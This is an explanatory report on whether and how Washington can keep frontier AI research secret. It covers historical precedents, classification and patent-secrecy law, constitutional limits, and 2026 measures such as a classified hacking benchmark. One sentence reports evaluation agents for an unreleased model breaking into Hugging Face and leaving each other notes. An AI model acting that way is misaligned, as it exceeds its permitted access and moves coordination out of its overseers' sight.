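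The US government already had an expert panel for this kind of problem, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 the researchers agreed to pause similar work. Officials could not find a workable way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them, and flu experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its recommendation, and the journals published both by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad.

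Within six months, the dispute led to a policy on how federal agencies should review the risky research they fund. In October 2014 the White House went further and paused new funding for some experiments that could make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Both measures worked through federal research funding, and neither made the published work secret. Leung sees a similar pattern in biotechnology as a whole. American officials first treated it as a source of economic growth, and security became a central concern only around the time of the 2001 anthrax attacks, nearly thirty years after scientists first spliced genes.

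### AI before 2025

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, became the leading approach to AI after a Canadian team won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in autumn 2012. Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016, according to Leung. In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven, which used image recognition to sort through drone video. The Pentagon had taken four and a half years to build a programme around a published technique. Google worked on Maven, but after its employees protested, it said in 2018 that it wouldn't renew the contract.

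The Pentagon created its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces, a year after Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that August. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The report came nine months after OpenAI announced its GPT-3 language model and twenty months before ChatGPT. The Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 later replaced came in October 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT and twelve years after the image-recognition contest.

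The White House published a national plan for AI research in October 2016. China's State Council published a broader AI plan in July 2017, sixteen months after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The Chinese plan was mostly about research and industry, like much of what Beijing has published on AI since.

The delays seem to be shrinking. About two months passed between Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in spring 2026 and Executive Order 14409. But the order made cooperation voluntary for companies. Governments might respond faster to each new AI model and still take years to adopt a law as demanding as the Atomic Energy Act.

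### Why armed forces adopt slowly

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that armed forces take especially long to absorb general-purpose technologies. Such a technology has many uses, keeps improving, and delivers its full benefit only after people develop complementary inventions and reorganise their work. Factories, for example, gained a great deal from electricity only once they gave each machine its own motor, instead of replacing one steam engine with one electric motor.

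Electricity also changed warfare gradually. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it for routine operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, an inventor and officer who understood electricity better than almost anyone in the Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Submarines, a much narrower technology, spread faster. The first modern one entered American service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s.

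Michael Horowitz argues that armed forces adopt an innovation more readily when it costs little and requires little reorganisation. In 2018 he suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gap between them, though he noted the cost of computing power could prevent this. Ding and Dafoe expect countries with strong civilian AI industries to keep an advantage. They point to Russia before the First World War, where the armed forces sponsored electrical research and bought equipment, but the country had too few electrical companies and trained people. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders. Ding and Dafoe accept that one case can't prove a general theory, and that adoption may have become faster since.

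Recent evidence on how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI is mixed. It opened its chatbot site GenAI.mil only 54 days after the order to build it, and by August 2026 the site had 1.7 million active users, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). But giving office workers a chatbot is a smaller change than reorganising work around AI, much as replacing a factory's steam engine was a smaller change than rebuilding the factory. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Steckler finds that AI already helps with intelligence analysis and decisions, but expects it to spread less easily in physical systems such as drones. Reorganisation can also cause delay. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticises the Pentagon for moving the successor to its Joint AI Center into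 its research office, where new projects must go through slow budget procedures.

Secrecy can begin early even when a technology is adopted slowly. American physicists stopped publishing on fission five years before the first atomic bomb was built, and the NSA considered Diffie and Hellman's method classified before most businesses had any use for it.

### What came before early secrecy

Leung describes the politics of a new technology as a contest between the state, companies and researchers. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from danger, companies want profit, and researchers want to do and publish their work. As the technology matures, the state comes to depend on companies for the best products but also tries harder to stop them from spreading those products abroad. This happened in aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. It also fits AI in 2026, when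 the government sought faster access to frontier models and restricted exports of one. Leung's model is less useful for predicting when governments will act. Leung suspects that they impose fewer security limits on technologies that began in civilian life, as AI did, but says the three cases don't provide enough evidence to test this.

Four conditions seem to have helped early secrecy take hold: war, government funding, a small number of producers and a clear weapon.

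War was the biggest factor in how quickly fission research became secret. Szilard had argued for secrecy since 1935 without much success, but Breit persuaded American editors to accept it within weeks while France was falling, even though the United States was still neutral. The United States and China are not at war, but a war over Taiwan could change officials' and researchers' attitudes just as quickly.

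Government money mattered more for enforcing secrecy than for starting it. American physicists began withholding papers when the government had spent almost nothing on their work. Grants later gave the NSA some influence over cryptographers, and federal funding was the main way officials could influence flu research. Private investors pay for most frontier AI. Agencies can set conditions on the models they buy but have much less control over research that companies fund themselves.

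Having few producers makes secrecy easier only if all of them cooperate. Very few laboratories could measure the neutrons from fission in 1939, yet Joliot's refusal in Paris was enough to end the secrecy pact. Only a few American companies can build the most capable AI models, which should make secrecy easier to organise. But Chinese companies that publish their models' weights could now undermine it as Joliot did, because they have commercial reasons to keep publishing and no reason to trust an American request to stop.

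Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the last, a clear weapon. Mythos demonstrated its hacking ability to officials, whereas in 1939 Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr could reasonably doubt that anyone would build an atomic bomb. But a model that finds software flaws also helps people fix them. Encryption and flu research could also be used for both harm and protection, and the people who needed the information for protection became strong opponents of secrecy.

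On these four conditions, AI in late 2026 looks more like cryptography around 1980 than fission in 1940. The main rivals are not at war, most of the funding is private, and foreign developers can publish what American officials would like to hide. The cryptography precedent suggests that the government will use export rules, voluntary review and occasional secrecy orders, and that companies and researchers will resist all three.

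Unlike Hellman's work on cryptography, which needed little more than paper, frontier AI needs enormous data centres. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the basic science behind the atomic bomb was already public, and that building a weapon required infrastructure the government could supply. They propose the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. The comparison is stronger for model weights, which are produced in data centres, than for training methods that an engineer can explain in conversation.

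### How famous cases mislead

Four technologies are too few to show which condition matters most. Fission was developed during a war, had a clear use as a weapon and was understood by only a small group of experts, so nobody can tell whether secrecy would have held without one of these conditions. Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to decide that a condition was present.

The choice of cases can also bias the answer. Ding and Dafoe note that a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, leaves out electricity. Historians tend to write about technologies that produced a dramatic weapon or a public fight. Agencies ignored others for decades, so a sample of famous cases probably makes governments look more alert than they are. Successful secrecy can make them look less alert, because it hides cases in which they acted early. If the British government had never revealed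 its early work on public-key cryptography, histories of the field would begin with the work at Stanford, and nobody outside government would know that officials had classified the idea before it became public.

The cases are also almost all American, so they help little in predicting how long Beijing would take. A Chinese leader doesn't have to persuade a legislature like Congress, and in none of them did China's economic agencies have to weigh wide use of a technology against secrecy.

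Hindsight affects the starting date as well. The delay for fission is measured from January 1939 because the bomb worked, although most physicists at the time thought a weapon was far off or impossible. For AI, a forecaster could start from the image-recognition contest in 2012, ChatGPT in 2022 or Mythos in 2026. If officials classified a company's training methods in 2028, the delay would be sixteen, six or two years, respectively.

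## Can the US government classify information that an AI company produced?

The government usually cannot classify information that a company produced with its own money and without government involvement. The ordinary classification system covers only the government's own information. Two other laws let officials impose secrecy on private work, but one is limited to nuclear technology and the other to patent applications. Companies can bring their work into the ordinary system, mostly by signing government contracts, and several frontier AI companies already have contracts with the Pentagon.

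Suppose a company with no government contract uses its own engineers, its own computers and investors' money to find a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Officials badly want to keep the method from China. The company would probably like to keep it secret too, but an engineer might want to publish it, or the managers might decide that a famous paper would help them more than a short lead over competitors.

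### The conditions in Executive Order 13526

Executive Order 13526 still set the classification rules in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A month later, Lauren Harper objected in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that executive orders still govern almost all classification. Nothing appears to have replaced Executive Order 13526 since then.

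Under the White House order, an official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold.

- **Authority:** the official has original classification authority, which is written power to decide that something is secret in the first place. The president, the vice-president and designated agency heads have it and can delegate it.
- **Ownership or control:** the government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
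- **Subject:** the information fits one of eight categories, which range from weapons and intelligence methods to "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security".
- **Damage:** the official can identify or describe the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to do.

The training method would meet three of these conditions. Many officials have the authority to classify it, and the category for science and technology is broad enough to cover it. The damage is easy to describe, since a Chinese company that copied the method could train ten frontier models with the computing power it now needs for one. But the government doesn't own or control the method, and didn't make it or pay for it. The order also defines "information" as something the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so the company's method doesn't count as information under the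 order.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security, but this protection is limited. A paper on why large neural networks learn would probably count as basic research, but a method for training a better model looks more like engineering. An official who thinks frontier AI is a weapon will also see a clear link to national security. The rule mostly helps academics with government grants, whose work might otherwise meet the ownership condition.

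Two smaller limits could matter more to companies. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition. A company could fairly complain that they had done so if the government owned shares in a rival and classified the company's work. Officials are also supposed to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, but the order says this rule gives nobody a right to go to court.

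A president could remove the ownership condition at any time, because presidents made it as a rule for their own officials, but removing it would achieve little by itself. The order's penalties, such as reprimands, suspension, dismissal and loss of access to classified information, apply to government employees, contractors, grantees and others with a formal tie to an agency. They would not affect a company that has no clearance and wants no contract. Officials would need a statute to punish that company or stop it from publishing.

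### How a company's work becomes the government's information

If the Pentagon pays an AI company to adapt its training method for a targeting system, the company is producing information for the government, and an official can classify the result. A contractor's employee who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

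After that decision, classification can extend to new documents with little further thought. Agencies write classification guides, which list what to mark and at what level. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material, or applies a guide, must carry the markings into each new document, and needs no special authority to do so. This is called derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for every original decision, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. If a guide covered "ways to reduce the computing power needed for targeting models", the company's engineers would have to work out which of their own notes fell under it.

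Signing a contract doesn't give the government control over what the company already knew. A 2006 Pentagon manual for cleared contractors explained that officials could classify a company's independent work only if it incorporated secrets the government had already shown the company, or if the government first acquired a property interest in it. A regulation has since replaced the manual, but the order still contains the ownership condition behind that advice. In practice, independent work is hard to keep separate because engineers move between projects. An engineer who reads a secret requirement and improves the commercial model the next day may have built on classified information without noticing.

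A shared test is harder to judge. When a developer lends the NSA a model under the voluntary scheme in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the government can classify the test results because it produced them. That reasoning doesn't cover the model, which the government only borrows, on terms that are supposed to protect the developer's intellectual property and limit use and disclosure.

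An aggressive official might argue that a model running on the NSA's computers is "under the control" of the government. The current order on classification, Executive Order 13526, doesn't define control, so the official would have some room to argue this. But President Clinton's 1995 order defined it as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information, which would exclude a borrowed model. And a developer that suspected the NSA of planning this would stop volunteering its models.

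Whether the government can classify the results of a joint project depends almost entirely on its agreement with the company. If the government pays part of the cost and gets rights in the results, it can classify them. It could also buy the company's training method. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government would probably owe compensation if it took the method without the company's consent.

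Secrecy agreements also weaken a company's or employee's right to speak. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had promised the agency. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government had not claimed in the case that the book contained classified information. An engineer who signs a government secrecy agreement is in a similar position, but one who has signed only the company's agreement can publish if the company allows it.

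A contractor that thinks an agency has classified too much can challenge the decision, and the order forbids retaliation, but an answer may take a long time. ISOO reports that the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. Most of those probably came from members of the public who wanted old records, but an AI company whose method will be out of date in a year needs a faster answer.

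### Nuclear information, which needs no stamp

The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception to the ownership condition. It defines Restricted Data as all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material that goes into them, or using that material to produce energy, except what the government has released. The definition applies regardless of who produced or paid for the data, and it covers new discoveries without anyone having to decide that they are secret. Executive Order 13526 leaves this information to the Act.

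The government has applied the Act to a private company's invention at least once. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In June 2001 the US Department of Energy announced that it had classified some of the company's privately generated information as Restricted Data. No other case of this kind is publicly known. The company continued to develop the technology with American partners under the required security measures.

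SILEX shows that officials can classify a private invention while its owners keep working on it. The case is weak evidence about what would happen if an AI company resisted, because Silex Systems wanted access to the American market, its process could help make bomb material, Australia's government was cooperating with Washington on the secrecy, and nobody took the matter to court.

The one real court fight over "born secret" information began in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, forbade publication while the case continued. The Atomic Energy Act helped the government a good deal because it expressly allows officials to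 ask a court for such an order.

The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information and the government dropped the case. As a result, no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional, and Mark and Scher note that Warren's decision does not bind other courts. For an AI company with a lead of a few months, a six-month ban could have the same effect as a permanent one, even though lawyers often treat *United States v. Progressive* as a government defeat.

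Most AI research, including the training method, has nothing to do with Restricted Data. But an AI company could produce some by accident. If a model produced a new finding about nuclear weapon design, that finding would arguably be classified immediately, even if a customer had asked the question out of curiosity.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to people who have never dealt with the government. Patent Office staff check new applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the defence agencies. If an agency's head thinks publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, according to its 2025 notice in the Federal Register.

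The order delays the patent and forbids the inventor, and anyone else who knows about the invention, to disclose it. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the inventor can do little about it. The government must renew a peacetime order every year, but it can do so indefinitely. The inventor can petition the Patent Office and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, often without knowing what prompted the order. Inventors have a legal right to compensation, but a House committee called it "more illusory than real" in 1980. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The latest version the public can read dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons.

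The mildest secrecy orders only restrict exports and let the inventor share the idea for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest forbid all disclosure and require secure storage, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the Patent Office's yearly figures up to fiscal 2024.

| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
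|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

The 2025 row relies on weaker sources. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives the total and the number for private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since then, gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 lifted. Adding the new orders to Aftergood's 2024 total and subtracting those lifted gives exactly the 2025 total, so the numbers are probably right.

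None of the 356 secrecy orders issued in 2024 applied to a private inventor, so that year's jump is not evidence of a new wave of secrecy over private technology. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of them. The largest group, 145, were export-control orders, and only 94 were for classified information. The NSA, the agency most likely to care about frontier AI, sponsored two, after none in the previous four years. The figures don't show what any of the inventions were, so some may well involve AI.

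An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Most algorithmic secrets are more valuable as trade secrets, because a patent eventually discloses the method to competitors. The company could also publish first, since American law lets an inventor apply for a patent up to a year after publication. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 widened this loophole, and that officials seldom impose secrecy orders on inventions that are already public. The Act is therefore a serious danger for a start-up that needs patents to attract investors, but only a slight one for a large AI company that intends to keep its methods secret.

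### Can officials classify something that is already out?

The LessWrong writer who predicted broad classification argued that the government can classify information after someone leaks it, then prosecute the leaker and keep the evidence out of court. The order does allow the government to classify government information after it has been disclosed, under conditions that depend on how it was disclosed.

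- **After an official release:** the agency's head must approve each document in writing and find that secrecy is needed to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage". The agency must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.
- **After a request for unreleased records:** the agency can classify them if they meet the usual conditions, but it must go document by document, under the direction of its head, its deputy head or a designated senior official.
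- **After a leak:** classified information stays classified even if it is all over the internet. Nothing in the order stops an official from classifying other leaked government information for the first time, provided it meets the usual conditions.

These rules don't help officials with a company's research paper. The paper was never government information, and nobody could quietly recover it after thousands of people had downloaded it. Officials could still classify their own analysis of the paper, including a finding that the method works better than its inventors realise.

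The writer's examples are less convincing than they look. The best is Hillary Clinton's emails, which did involve late classification. The State Department marked more than 2,000 of them as classified in 2015 and 2016, mostly at the lowest level, while preparing to release them in response to a records request. But the emails were a Secretary of State's official correspondence, and the department was reviewing them before release rather than reacting to a leak. The FBI also found 110 emails containing information that was already classified when they were sent, so part of the dispute wasn't about late classification.

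The government can also withhold information without classifying it, as it did with the Abu Ghraib photographs. After news organisations published pictures of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners in 2004, the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the rest. The government first relied on the privacy and physical safety exemptions in the freedom of information law. When an appeals court rejected its safety argument, Congress passed a law in 2009 that let the defence secretary withhold the pictures by certifying that their release would endanger Americans. The government kept many of them back for years.

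The AT&T documents are the closest parallel to a leak from an AI company because they came from a private business, but they did not become classified after they leaked. Mark Klein, a retired technician, revealed in 2006 that AT&T had a room in San Francisco where the NSA could copy internet traffic. AT&T wanted the documents sealed as trade secrets. The government asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit under the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a case when disclosure would harm national security. But its lawyers told the judge they claimed no privilege over the information in Klein's own statement.

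The writer is still partly right about the result, since Klein's disclosures didn't lead to a judgment against AT&T. Congress prevented one by giving the telephone companies immunity in 2008. Officials who can't classify a document may be able to keep it out of court, or get Congress to pass a law that makes it useless there.

### The Espionage Act doesn't depend on the stamp

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, decades before the modern classification system. Its main sections protect information "relating to the national defense" and don't mention classification levels. In a typical leak case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant wilfully gave such information to someone not entitled to have it. If the information wasn't in a document or other physical form, they must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could hurt the United States or help a foreign country.

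A classification mark is useful evidence that the government considered the information dangerous and tried to keep it secret, but a jury could convict without one, and a mark doesn't guarantee a conviction. One section of the Act does require classified information, but it covers codes and intercepted communications. Classifying information after it is disclosed therefore matters less to a leaker than the LessWrong exchange suggests. The Constitution forbids Congress to make a past act criminal, so classifying the information later can't make a lawful disclosure a crime, and it isn't needed to prosecute a disclosure that was already criminal.

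Courts have rarely had to decide whether a private company's own technology can be national defence information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly, to cover military matters and related preparedness. Four years later, in *United States v. Heine*, an appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had used sources that anyone could lawfully consult. The Espionage Act might cover a closely guarded AI training method that the armed forces relied on, but a prosecutor would have to explain who was "entitled" to receive it even though no official had ever controlled access and the company could have shown it to anyone.

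Theft is simpler to prosecute under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, even if the secrets aren't classified. The law protects a company's decision to keep its method secret, but it can't be used against a company that decides to publish.

Leak trials are also awkward for the government. Mark and Scher explain that prosecutors may have to confirm that the leaked information is accurate, or reveal more secrets to prove the harm, so agencies often prefer to discipline the leaker themselves. That works when the leaker has a clearance to revoke, but not when the leaker is an AI company's engineer who never had one.

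### What the Constitution allows

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. Mark and Scher argue that classifying private AI research would lead to a "classic" prior restraint as soon as the government tried to stop someone from publishing. Classification alone isn't a prior restraint. The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, were already classified when newspapers obtained them in 1971, and the constitutional fight began when the government asked judges to forbid publication.

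The newspapers won. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat that phrase as the test for a ban on AI research, and they expect the government would need hard evidence rather than a forecast to meet it.

They also think that free-speech law probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms in code that other engineers can read, discuss and teach. Weights are more like instructions to a machine, because people don't read trillions of numbers to learn each other's ideas. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal trial court in California ruled for him in 1996.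 An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code like his was protected speech, but declined to extend that protection to the machine-readable version. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding precedent.

Judges could disagree with either half of Mark and Scher's argument. Bernstein was an academic who wanted to teach, whereas a company's method is commercial property. Courts have also often upheld rules aimed at what software does instead of what it expresses. When prosecutors charged an engineer with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, he argued that code was speech, but the court let the charge stand. As for weights, some researchers publish them so that others can study them. A lawyer could also reasonably argue that no one can separate what a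 language model does from what it expresses, because it produces language.

If Mark and Scher are right, officials have the clearest power to classify model weights, which need it least because companies can secure them and already want to. Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard, but the Constitution probably protects them from classification.

Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend than classifying research. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme that has clear standards and quick decisions, lets applicants go to court, and requires the government to justify a refusal. The government might not have to prove immediate danger. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

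Few of these questions reach a judge. In a search of legal databases, Nestor found only two cases that raised a free-speech objection to a patent secrecy order. In one, the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles sued only after the Air Force had lifted its order, and the court ruled that they no longer had an injury it could fix. In the other, the plaintiff never identified a secrecy order. The lack of rulings against secrecy orders is therefore poor evidence that the orders are constitutional.

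### Could Congress create Restricted Data for AI?

Mark and Scher conclude that existing law doesn't let any agency classify private AI research, and that Congress would have to grant that power clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress before they decide questions of great economic or political importance. Whether to impose secrecy on a whole industry's research would surely be such a question.

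The Defense Production Act, which some expect a president to use, is a poor substitute. It lets the president make companies fill government orders first, allocate materials and demand information from companies. Officials could perhaps use it to learn about the training method, but Mark and Scher see nothing in it that would let the government forbid the company to tell others. However, they note that nobody challenged President Biden's use of the Act for AI reporting before President Trump revoked the order. A company that depends on federal goodwill may obey a legally doubtful demand, and judges often defer to presidents who invoke national security.

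Mark and Scher suggest a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. It would let agencies classify kinds of AI research wherever the work took place, and publishing that research would carry penalties like those for other secrets. They compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, and note that no non-state group is publicly known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. They offer the law as a legally workable example and don't ask lawmakers to put it first.

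The case for such a law is that officials today might have no lawful way to act in time if a company were about to publish a method that would help China or a terrorist group build a dangerous model.

Writing the definition would be very hard. The Restricted Data rules cover a whole field until officials release what is harmless, so even unforeseen discoveries start out secret. Congress could do that in 1946 because the government had run most of the important work and a bomb needs rare materials. The same approach to AI would make ordinary university teaching illegal until an official cleared it. A short list of forbidden subjects would be fairer and stand up better in court, but officials would have to guess which discoveries will matter. A training method that cut costs by 90% would probably not be on the list, because nobody had thought of it when Congress wrote the law.

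Secrecy would also do little good if Chinese or European researchers found the same method and published it. The best candidates for an AI version of Restricted Data would be narrow and hard to rediscover, such as the weights of a model with exceptional hacking ability. Ordinary efficiency improvements would be much worse candidates.

### What officials could do about the training method

The company's own choices largely determine which laws apply to its method.

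| What happens | Main legal tool | What officials could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the method as a trade secret | Company contracts and trade-secret law | Only the government's own analysis of it |
| It applies for a patent | Invention Secrecy Act | The invention, for as long as they renew the order |
| It lets the NSA test a model trained with the method | Executive Order 13526 | The NSA's results, but probably not the method |
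| It adapts the method under a Pentagon contract | Executive Order 13526 and the contract | The adapted version, but not the original |
| It sells the method to the government | Executive Order 13526 and the terms of sale | The method, if the company also agrees to stay silent |
| Its model works out part of a nuclear weapon design | Atomic Energy Act | The weapon information, but not the method |
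| An engineer sells the method to a Chinese agency | Economic Espionage Act, and perhaps the Espionage Act | Nothing new, but they could prosecute the engineer |
| The company decides to publish | A court order against publication | Possibly the method, for a time |

Officials could also use export controls to keep the method from foreigners. These controls are hardest to apply to publication, because publishing makes the method available to everyone at once.

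If the government learned of the paper a day before release and went to court, it would have no AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to cite. Its lawyers could use Mythos's hacking ability to show that some models are dangerous, which is more evidence than they had when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025. But that evidence concerns a finished model. The paper's method would do harm only after a rival had read the paper, built or rented a data centre, trained a model and used it against the United States, so a judge would struggle to call the harm direct or immediate.

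The government would have a better chance if the paper explained something that people could misuse the same day, such as how to strip the safeguards from a model that millions had already downloaded. Even if it didn't, a nervous judge might briefly ban publication while both sides prepared their arguments, as Warren did in 1979. The company would probably win on appeal, unless someone else had published the method by then.

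## What has Washington already kept secret or restricted about frontier AI?

In June 2026 the US government ordered a secret test of frontier AI models' hacking ability and used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. By August it had also written rules for reviewing new models, and it kept those rules private but unclassified. As far as the public knows, none of these actions classified a company's model weights or training methods.

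### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review system for frontier models. Companies can opt out of one part of the system, but not the classified part.

The classified part is a benchmark, a standard set of tests that measure how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. Breaking Defense points out that developers can't opt out of that decision, and Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute warned that being labelled "isn't voluntary at all". The NSA can test a model that is already on sale without the developer's help.

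The label creates no legal duties by itself, but developers still want to know who applies it and how. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the secret benchmark with the European Union's published criteria. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, so a developer there can work out whether the presumption applies, while an American developer has to ask about its own status. Tech Policy Press counts the secret benchmark among the order's accountability gaps, and outsiders have no way to check that the NSA holds every company to the same standard.

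A voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Developers can also help choose those partners, which get early access so they can find and fix flaws in important systems before attackers do. Officials once planned a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026).

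The White House also specified in the order that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But this clause only limits how officials can interpret that section, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

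The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the design could leave gaps if big developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It adds that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target. That risk is practical because Mythos found flaws in classified networks.

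### A finished framework that nobody published

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmark and the thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. The White House could therefore lawfully share the framework with people who have no security clearance.

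On 4 August administration officials discussed the rulebook with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Forlini (2026) reported that day for *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Reporters disagree about whether developers saw it before the meeting and whether they agreed to it. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor reported just before the meeting that the big developers had not yet seen any details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, wrote that the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. Both could be right, since the companies may have agreed privately.

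People familiar with the briefing described some of the terms to Nolan and other reporters.

- **Models:** the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national-security risk".
- **Timing:** companies hand over a model up to 30 days before release, as close to ready for launch as possible.
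- **Reviewers:** officials from across the administration do the work, with no single agency in charge.
- **Security:** the model sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and "employees" face limits on using it.

Nolan took the last term to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to their model during the review. That would be a serious intrusion, because developers use unreleased models for their own research. But the leaked wording could also refer to government employees, and outsiders can't tell which is meant without the text.

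The order lets a developer ask about a model that is still under development, but the leaked terms discourage companies from submitting early versions. A review just before launch would miss dangers that appear earlier, such as this year's break-in at Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model and had begun leaving each other notes in early May.

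Open models appear to be exempt from the vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico's E&E News the day after the meeting. The vetting would therefore leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. One practical reason for the exemption is that the NSA can download an open model the day it is released and test it indefinitely without permission, although it would still get no early warning.

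### Objections to the secrecy, and a defence

Smaller developers object mainly because of competition. The administration generally left them and open-source companies out of the briefings, and a company that knows the terms of a review can prepare for it months ahead instead of guessing. Nolan reports that some people also argue that leaving open models out could hurt their developers, because customers may turn to closed models that look government-approved.

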